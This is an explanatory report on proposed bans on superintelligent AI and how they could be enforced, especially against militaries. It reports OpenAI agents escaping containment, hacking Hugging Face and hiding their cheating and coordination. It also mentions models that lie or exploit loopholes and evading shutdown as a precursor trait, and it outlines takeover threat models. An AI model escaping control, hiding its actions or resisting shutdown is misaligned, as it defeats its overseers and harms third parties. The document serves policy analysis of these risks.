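# Government AI research under a ban on advanced AI, and the response to violators and unaligned systems

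## What the proposed bans would prohibit

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build an AI system far more capable than people. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the legal definitions vary. No such system exists, and as of December 2026 no country appears to have such a ban in force. The existing proposals are a public statement, two versions of a model treaty, a bill in the US Congress, another in the British Parliament, and a draft that a campaign group has shown to American legislators. They forbid rather different things, which affects how they could be enforced. Inspectors enforcing a ban on "dangerous" systems would first have to decide which systems are dangerous, a step they could skip if the law instead limited large computer clusters.

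The drafters worry mostly about large neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then adjust the same weights further, in what they call post-training, until the network answers questions or carries out tasks. Engineers choose the data, the network's structure and the training procedure, but nobody programs its behaviour line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the system, which takes far less computing than training it.

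Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A network with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second and would take about 32 years to do this, so developers link thousands of chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to hide.

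*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the fear behind the bans. An AI system's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody can give it a chosen goal by editing its weights, or be certain how it will act in situations that its training did not cover. Yet the systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A system is unaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. If developers built an unaligned system that outperformed people at everything, people might be unable to stop it. It could kill them deliberately, for instance to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom the paper quotes, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023, and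 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25 per cent.

The main dispute is whether the danger is large enough to justify a ban. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, while most put the odds lower. The evidence that developers are falling behind in controlling AI comes from present models, which users can trick past their safeguards and which sometimes lie or exploit loopholes. Predicting everyone's death from those faults is a long extrapolation. Scher and colleagues do not claim to prove it, but they argue that even a 10 per cent risk is intolerable when the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. Opponents such as Daniel Castro, president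 of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that a ban would forgo medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). The heads of several AI companies want to slow development without prohibiting its end point.

### Outcome bans, compute bans and research bans

An outcome ban forbids building a system with certain abilities, however it is built. Everything else stays legal, including enormous training runs that produce a system without those abilities. On paper, this is the narrowest kind of ban and the one that most directly targets what people fear. But developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce, so a breach may become apparent only after the forbidden system exists. Regulators would also have to decide when improvement across a broad range of abilities becomes unacceptable, a difficulty that TechRadar's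 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises about the American bill.

A compute ban forbids training a model with more than a set number of operations, regardless of what the model can do. People may still use existing models and train small ones. The limit is crude because it also prohibits large models that would have been harmless, but inspectors can check compliance by counting chips and the hours they run. The limit also becomes less effective over time, since better algorithms and data produce a more capable system from the same number of operations.

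A research ban forbids work on particular methods, such as ways of getting more ability out of the same compute, because these would weaken a limit on compute. Work on other methods stays legal, and so does using what already exists. This is probably the hardest of the three proposed bans to enforce, because the only evidence of a violation may be a few people and a notebook.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a petition with no legal force that calls for a pure outcome ban. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed its call to forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public is firmly in favour. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and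 Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Statement doesn't specify a threshold, an inspector or a penalty, which must have made it easier for people with such different politics to sign.

### MIRI's treaty and its revision

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has twice proposed details that the Statement leaves out. The first proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

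Article I of that treaty obliges each state that joins not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so, and to assist or at least not impede reasonable measures against development elsewhere. It is modeled on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which only obliges nuclear-armed states not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. The drafters went further because the nuclear treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they believed that even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable.

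The treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that any AI development exceeding its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser has to prove only that the training run was larger than allowed, not what the developer intended or what the system could do. In practice, the treaty therefore enforces its ban on superintelligence by restricting compute.

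Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's technical governance team, published the revised agreement in November 2025. These are its main limits, with the one on post-training taken from MIRI's *Summary* of the text:

| Activity | Rule in the revised agreement |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, prior approval and monitoring |
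| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100 chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and provide roughly as much computing capacity as a well-funded university laboratory owns and far more than a home computer has. The earlier treaty sets the same limit and counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a job together. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100 chips, would exceed the limit.

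The chip limit would do a lot to enforce the ban on large training runs but very little to enforce the duty to report mid-sized ones. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would be legal without monitoring, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a banned run, or four at the half-speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. They would pass 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in one to two weeks.

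These limits are well below the scale at which companies already train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴; training either again would be illegal. According to MIRI, some 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model by the time any agreement takes effect than it does today. Existing models could stay in use, and the agreement's technical body could authorise special runs, for instance for safety or medical purposes.

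For a run in the middle band, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve, and the technical body may pause the run if it objects to what it finds.

The research rules cover training methods for general-purpose AI that would bring superintelligence much nearer or sharply cut the compute it needs. They also cover other research, including work on more efficient AI chips, new ways of making them, and training spread over many separate locations. Some of this work would be dangerous mainly because it would help people hide training from inspectors. The technical body could place a topic under review or prohibit it. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation remain unrestricted.

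The two MIRI texts differ on who governs. The treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) and ten for states that the other parties elect by region. Each member has one vote and a majority decides almost everything, so the permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. In the revised agreement, the council starts with only the United States and China, may stay that way, and acts by unanimity.

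The change seems to be a concession to the United States and China, neither of which is likely to let 13 other governments outvote it on its most valuable industry. But if unanimity applies throughout, the council cannot make a finding against either country without that country's consent. This is presumably one reason the agreement also has each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services. Both texts also provide for "Protective Actions", up to military force, against those who build superintelligence anyway.

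MIRI says the prohibitions would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades, whereas the American bill's ban would be permanent.

### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before its full text was available (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The definition changed before the text was released. Their first one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their press release introducing the bill three weeks later, they described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains"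 (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

The September 3 wording would have covered a system that was only as good as people, and a prosecutor might have tried to apply it to models already on sale. The later wording requires a system to be better than people in most domains rather than all, so it is still broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, which is a test similar to MIRI's.

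The bill also covers systems that show precursor traits. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, lists these as evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks, help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This clause could have the most effect. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, so a regulator could argue that current models already show one of the listed traits, without having to prove anything about "most domains".

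The forbidden acts include developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing advanced AI systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and owning or funding them, according to HK01. Sanders and Casar's ban would apply to any "person or entity", which leaves unclear whether it would bind government agencies. Violators could face prison, and companies could be dissolved. A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

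The House bill pairs its permanent outcome ban with a temporary compute ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill's general threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. Above it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system, or deploy one not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval. The threshold is ten times MIRI's, so the pause would not cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. A president who disliked the new department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause, which he would presumably dislike even more.

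The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a separate bill that Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI.

The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September with cross-party support. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says it would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. He calls it the first bill in the world to prohibit superintelligence, which is correct if announcements are not counted. He also reports that more than 70 parliamentarians urged the prime minister to adopt "ControlAI's UK bill", which seems to be the same bill.

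ControlAI has shared a draft with congressional offices of both American parties. Miotti describes it as an outcome ban that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. He rejects a global regulator of the kind MIRI's treaty would create and prefers a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. He defines superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that no human can control and that could outcompete humanity, but a court would need measurable criteria.

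A national ban would not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. To address this, the Sanders-Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, and the British bill includes a clause on diplomacy.

### What is law and what is only proposed

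None of these proposals is law. MIRI's texts are models for negotiators, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Sobel's bill was before Parliament in mid-September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the British and American measures as bills that seek a ban.

The American bill has a Senate version, S. 5493, and a House version, H.R. 10538. The Standard reported in November that both were in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. Bills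 lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and Sanders has said he will do so when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

They would then face the president's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He may not have meant the same thing by "superintelligence" as the bill does. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he has ordered federal documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which would make the government's term for all AI nearly the same as the bill's term for the kind it forbids.

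## Whether governments and militaries should be bound

A ban that applied only to companies would slow most governments too, at least for a while, because they get their most advanced AI from companies. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments recognised the geopolitical importance of superintelligence. If private laboratories had to stop and militaries did not, the researchers and chips could readily move to military projects.

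### What governments do with AI now

Some public institutions already train civilian models that MIRI's limits would forbid. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI would ban a run.

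Military laboratories also own suitable hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California runs El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US government uses for classified simulations of its nuclear weapons. It has more than 40,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic that AI training uses. At half its peak speed, El Capitan could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

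For the most capable models, however, the American military relies on private suppliers. In March 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with one of them, Anthropic, and designated it a supply chain risk, a step that *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) calls unprecedented. President Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*, negotiations had broken down over ethical questions about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

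Several Democrats responded with bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or nuclear launches. Senator Adam Schiff's would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, is meant to make the Pentagon's use of AI "secure and accountable". All three bills address how the armed forces use AI, and their stated aims do not include limiting the size of the models that the Pentagon could train.

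There is less public evidence about China. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, who are campaigning for ControlAI, claim that China is investing massively in AI for warfare, but they give no figures. In 2024 researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military assistant they had built from Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. So at least some Chinese military researchers also start from commercial models. Leahy and Alfour add that current AI has played a critical part in the Russo-Ukrainian war and the recent conflict between the United States and Iran.

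### Four ways to treat the state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the simplest proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for TIME. He wanted to shut down all large computing clusters and large training runs, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He was tempted by only one exception, for AI trained purely on biology problems and without text from the internet, and he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

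MIRI's draft treaty would apply its limits on training and research to each party's own government as well as to everyone in its jurisdiction. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, confirms that governments would also be barred from building superintelligence. But the treaty is less strict with armies than Yudkowsky's slogan suggests. It has no rule against AI in weapons, and a military could keep running the models it already had. The council may also authorise larger training runs for purposes the treaty doesn't list, so a defence ministry could apply for one. Approval would require a two-thirds vote and the agency director's judgement that the run was safe.

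ControlAI's outcome ban would leave other military AI legal, subject to regulation. Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI systems now in circulation. They want every country to ban superintelligence immediately, even if no other country does, because they think it would threaten the government of the country that built it as much as any other. A country that gave up precursors on its own would become weaker, so the rules on precursors would take effect only when enough states had joined.

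This is less generous to the armed forces than it sounds, because Leahy and Alfour also suggest sanctions, tariffs or embargoes against countries that put general-purpose AI into military command and control, as many defence ministries would like to do. Under ControlAI's position, someone would also have to decide when a precursor had become superintelligence, and the armed forces would probably want to make that decision themselves.

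A third design would give some states privileges, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. More than half a century later, all five nuclear states still have their weapons, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place.

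The standard inspection agreement lets even states without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, may be the first to use this exemption.

An AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China continue large training runs while forbidding everyone else's. Those two governments would find this easier to accept than a complete ban, and other governments would find it harder. It would also reward any state that reached the threshold for exemption before the cut-off date. A deeper objection is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, whereas the nuclear powers could control their weapons. MIRI's revised agreement gives the United States and China the first seats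 on its council but no right to train anything that other members may not. Both MIRI texts mainly distinguish members, which may own large numbers of AI chips under supervision, from non-members, which may not.

The last design is a single international project, the only place where anyone could legally do the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues list it among the alternatives to their plan and reject it for now, because an international body would not know how to align a superintelligence any better than a company does. They accept a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban later. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place.

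A ban without exemptions is the easiest of the four to inspect, because inspectors don't need to determine who ordered an oversized training run or why.

### Whether the American and British bills reach public agencies

The American bill would ban any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but it might not bind the Pentagon. The summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention federal agencies or the armed forces. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is about "AI oligarchs" and Big Tech.

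American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to rule that a federal agency was not a "person" who could challenge a patent under a 2011 law. "Entity" is a broader word, and a judge might well read it to include an agency, especially in a law that also aims to protect the government from being overthrown. But the penalties fit companies better than agencies, because a court can dissolve a corporation but not the Navy. A court could send an official to prison for up to 20 years, but only if federal prosecutors were willing to charge someone for work that the president had approved, and the new AI department would answer to the same president.

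Britain has a similar rule. An Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless it says so or necessarily implies it. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown and so did not apply to state prisons. The judges thought the ban would have worked better if it had bound the Crown, but this was not enough to imply that it did.

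The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced, refers to prohibiting the "development, deployment, and operation" of such systems but doesn't specify by whom. Without an express clause binding the Crown, a lawyer would have to argue that the Act's purpose would fail completely if the Ministry of Defence could build a superintelligence. That argument is stronger than the prisoner's, since exempting one smoker doesn't endanger the whole country. Still, a one-sentence express clause would be safer.

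*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Such measures seem even less likely than the bill to restrict the agencies responsible for national security.

### What existing law allows states to do

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. The Act does apply if someone later uses a military system for a civilian purpose, but a superintelligence could do damage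 long before then.

Arms control treaties bind armies, but the two that ban whole classes of unconventional weapons still leave room for defence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not ban anthrax outright, because scientists need some to test vaccines against it.

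The clause depends on purpose, which inspectors cannot see. A laboratory may begin by testing a vaccine against a known strain. Its researchers then make a strain to find out whether an enemy could defeat the vaccine. Next they build a device to test how far the germs would spread. Each step has a defensive explanation, but by the end the laboratory has most of a weapon.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The government said that all the work was defensive. Some arms control experts disagreed about the bomblet, because the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes. The Convention has no inspection body, which helped the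 Soviet Union to run Biopreparat, a far larger and plainly offensive programme, behind a civilian front.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also permits protective research, but a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, for all permitted purposes. The state must declare where it makes them, and inspectors may visit. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill many people, but it is far less than an army would need for a war, so the limit works even if the state is lying about its purpose.

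A "defensive research" clause in an AI ban would have the same weakness as the biological convention. A military could say, perhaps truthfully, that it needed to train a dangerous system to learn how to detect one or to test whether its networks could withstand one. Copying the chemical convention's limit on quantity would not help much, because no amount of superintelligence is harmless and one copy of the weights is enough to make more. A limit on training compute is a closer equivalent. MIRI's middle band, which allows supervised runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, resembles the chemical convention's one-tonne allowance. It lets researchers study fairly small models without letting them build the dangerous systems they say they need to defend against.

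### The arguments over an exemption

Defence is the most obvious reason to exempt the military. Leahy and Alfour say that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, is already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. An army without such tools would be at a disadvantage against one that had them. This is a strong argument for letting armies keep the AI they already have, which few of the proposals would take away, but a much weaker one for letting them build superintelligence. Sobel, in PoliticsHome, argues that no country could wield a superintelligence as a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

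A subtler case for exempting governments is that inspectors can recognise a forbidden training run only if they know what one looks like, and that knowledge will become outdated if nobody is allowed to do the work. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, and have relied on specialists from countries with nuclear weapons to judge whether a suspect programme was designing a bomb. But there are other ways to maintain this knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies have built, and a government spokesman told the House of Lords that it helps ministers assess serious AI risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If Anyone Builds It proposes that the treaty's agency test models from the permitted band, to measure how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute and lower the limits if necessary. Such testing seems enough to follow slow progress, but it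 might not be enough to recognise a completely new method.

Governments may also want a programme of their own as insurance, because a state that had stopped all its work would have no fallback if a rival's hidden programme came close to finishing. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Yet an insurance programme looks to other states like preparation to cheat. If the United States kept a team and a large cluster ready in case China broke the ban, China would see an American programme months from completion and would want one of its own. Each country would then have less warning if the other broke the ban. For much the same reason, the revised agreement lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, so that no member can stockpile enough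 for a quick breakout.

The main argument against an exemption is that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. A military's neural network is trained in the same kind of way as a company's, and the military can't interpret its weights either. Supporters of a state project might answer that governments would be more careful. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies don't require security clearances or follow the rules that protect American weapons technology, and a military laboratory would probably do better at both.

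That would help against spies, but it is less clear that it would help against the system itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Perhaps a military laboratory would have kept its agents on an isolated network and noticed sooner. But the public learned about this incident because a private victim and a private developer disclosed it. If something similar happened inside a classified programme, other governments might hear nothing, and the programme's own legislature might hear little.

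Secrecy also makes it harder for people to object. MIRI's treaty would protect whistleblowers, void any contract that silenced them and offer them asylum, partly because foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military sites. An exemption would remove these protections, because an engineer who disclosed an exempt project would not be reporting a violation and might go to prison for revealing a secret. Legislative committees with access to classified material can provide some of the same scrutiny, as they do for nuclear weapons, but each answers only to its own country.

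Scher and colleagues fear that, if developers managed to align a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. If those people worked in a defence ministry, they would also have an army. Critics fear that a ban would concentrate power too, because it would let governments track chips and researchers. MIRI answers that governments already restrict many technologies, including chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian, and that governments would also have to give up superintelligence. A military exemption would undermine that second point, because the public would accept the surveillance and lose the technology while the state kept it.

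There seems to be a good case for letting armies keep their existing models, but a poor one for letting them build superintelligence. The insurance argument is the only one that would still hold if everyone agreed about the danger, and its strength depends on how likely the other side is to cheat.

### Whether a ban restrains only honest states

Many sceptics think the other side is very likely to cheat. In their view, a treaty restrains states that would have behaved anyway, while ruthless states sign it and carry on. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil, but later invaded. If the most cautious American laboratory stopped and a secret programme in a dictatorship did not, the ban would make the result worse.

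A simple model helps show when this is right. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to a ban. A's leader values sole control of a superintelligence at 100, life under a ban that both sides keep at 60, life under a victorious rival at 20, and extinction at 0. If both states cheat, each has an even chance of building a superintelligence first. Any superintelligence, whoever builds it, has some chance of killing everyone. The table gives each outcome's value to A when its leader puts that chance at 5, 50 and 100 per cent, in that order. B's position is the same. The numbers are only illustrative.

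| | B keeps the ban | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 60 / 60 / 60 | 19 / 10 / 0 |
| A cheats | 95 / 50 / 0 | 57 / 30 / 0 |

At 5 per cent, the sceptics are right. If B keeps the ban, A gets 95 by cheating and 60 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 57 by cheating and 19 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cheat and get 57 when they could have had 60.

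At 50 per cent, A no longer wants to cheat against a partner that complies, since 60 is better than 50. But if A expects B to cheat, it should still cheat, because 30 is better than 10. The outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. Two governments that both feared superintelligence could still race to build it if neither could check what the other was doing. In this range, inspections are valuable even to states that want to comply, because they let each side know that the other is complying.

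If advanced AI were certain to kill everyone, including whoever built it, no state would gain by cheating on a ban. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that this is the real situation. It says that people who expect states to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of death, and it concedes that some state might take that gamble. But it argues that leaders who understood that they were in "a race to suicide" would keep the treaty for their own sake.

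This is correct, but it requires leaders to put the chance of extinction higher than many experts do. With these values, cheating against a compliant rival is attractive unless the leader puts that chance above 40 per cent. The 10 per cent chance that Scher and colleagues call intolerable would be enough only for a leader who valued life under the ban at more than 90, and so was already fairly content. A leader who was losing a war, or afraid of losing power, would be harder to persuade. Most politicians now seem to think of AI as a source of military and economic advantage, and would put the chance of extinction well below either figure.

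However, both the model and the claim that only honest states obey leave out punishment. Suppose A's leader still thinks the danger is only 5 per cent, but other states might discover the programme and shut it down before it finished, leaving A with sanctions and an outcome worth 10. If B complies, cheating is then not worthwhile for A when the chance of being caught in time is more than about 41 per cent. A state that is neither honest nor especially worried about the danger may therefore still comply if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught.

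The nuclear record fits this version better than the sceptics' version. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and first tested a bomb in 2006, so a very determined government took 21 years, though the treaty was hardly the only obstacle. A delay that long would be useful if researchers spent it learning how to align AI, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one government eventually built it. The United States and China might not expect anyone to punish them for breaking the ban. For those two, it would depend heavily on each being able to see what the other's military was doing.

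### Inspecting a military data centre

Militaries have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their computers, which may hold war plans, intelligence or weapon designs. Many of these computers have nothing to do with AI, but MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would still apply to them. It would cover El Capitan, a US supercomputer used for nuclear weapons simulations, which is more than 2,000 times that size.

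MIRI proposes keeping the same limits on training but inspecting sensitive sites differently. Under the revised agreement, these sites could have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. Under the earlier draft, inspectors should get only the information they need. They would need to know whether a forbidden training run was taking place, but not what the computers were doing instead.

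Nuclear inspectors have verified compliance with a treaty without full access to weapons sites. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted, with little disruption to the site. Under the same treaty, inspectors could not enter former missile factories, but they watched the gates and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

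No single instrument can do this for AI. According to the same paper, researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. MIRI therefore relies on physical differences between training and other work. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must exchange far more data than when they run a finished one, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could fit slow cables between the chips and check that nobody had replaced them. The site could then run existing models but would struggle to train large new ones, and the inspectors would not need to read any files.

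Slow cables would ruin El Capitan, because its processors also must exchange a lot of data to simulate a nuclear explosion. For such machines, the agreement suggests restricting numerical precision. Physicists often need to carry many digits through a calculation, whereas AI training works well with few. A mechanism on the chips that blocked fast low-precision arithmetic would make the machine much slower at training but let it continue its simulations. Someone would first have to build that mechanism and convince both sides that it was secure. MIRI believes a chip's owner could probably bypass the technology available today.

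Inspectors can also check an operator's declaration of what its chips have been doing by rerunning a sample of the work to see whether the results match. In the first MIRI draft, the reruns would happen at the international agency's facility, so an army would have to send its software abroad. The revised text has the technical body coordinate the reruns but doesn't specify a place, which might allow them to happen on the army's premises.

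*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more discreet method. A secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case would monitor each AI chip and check that it followed agreed rules. The data centre could have no connection to the outside world and release only a short statement that the chips had complied, which other states could verify. A military might accept this more readily than a visit from foreign engineers, although it would still have to trust that the device was not sending out anything else.

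If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off. This rule also applies to military sites, which makes the lighter treatment tolerable, because an army that refuses every form of inspection loses the use of its chips. The revised agreement also mentions devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army agreeing to install a remote off switch in its own computers, even if the other country could not use it alone.

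The easiest precaution is to keep AI chips away from military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a rule against building AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where any inspection could expose other secrets, and estimates that states could implement it within one or two years. That would leave fewer sites where access could be disputed. MIRI's drafters worry that the remaining special arrangements could look unfair to members whose data centres get the full inspection. The lightest checks would also apply at the sites where a government has the strongest motive to cheat. However good the checks were, they would cover only the data centres that governments had declared.

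## How a hidden programme would be found

A state that wanted to break the ban would put its chips at an undeclared site. Whether other states could find them would depend first on how many it needed.

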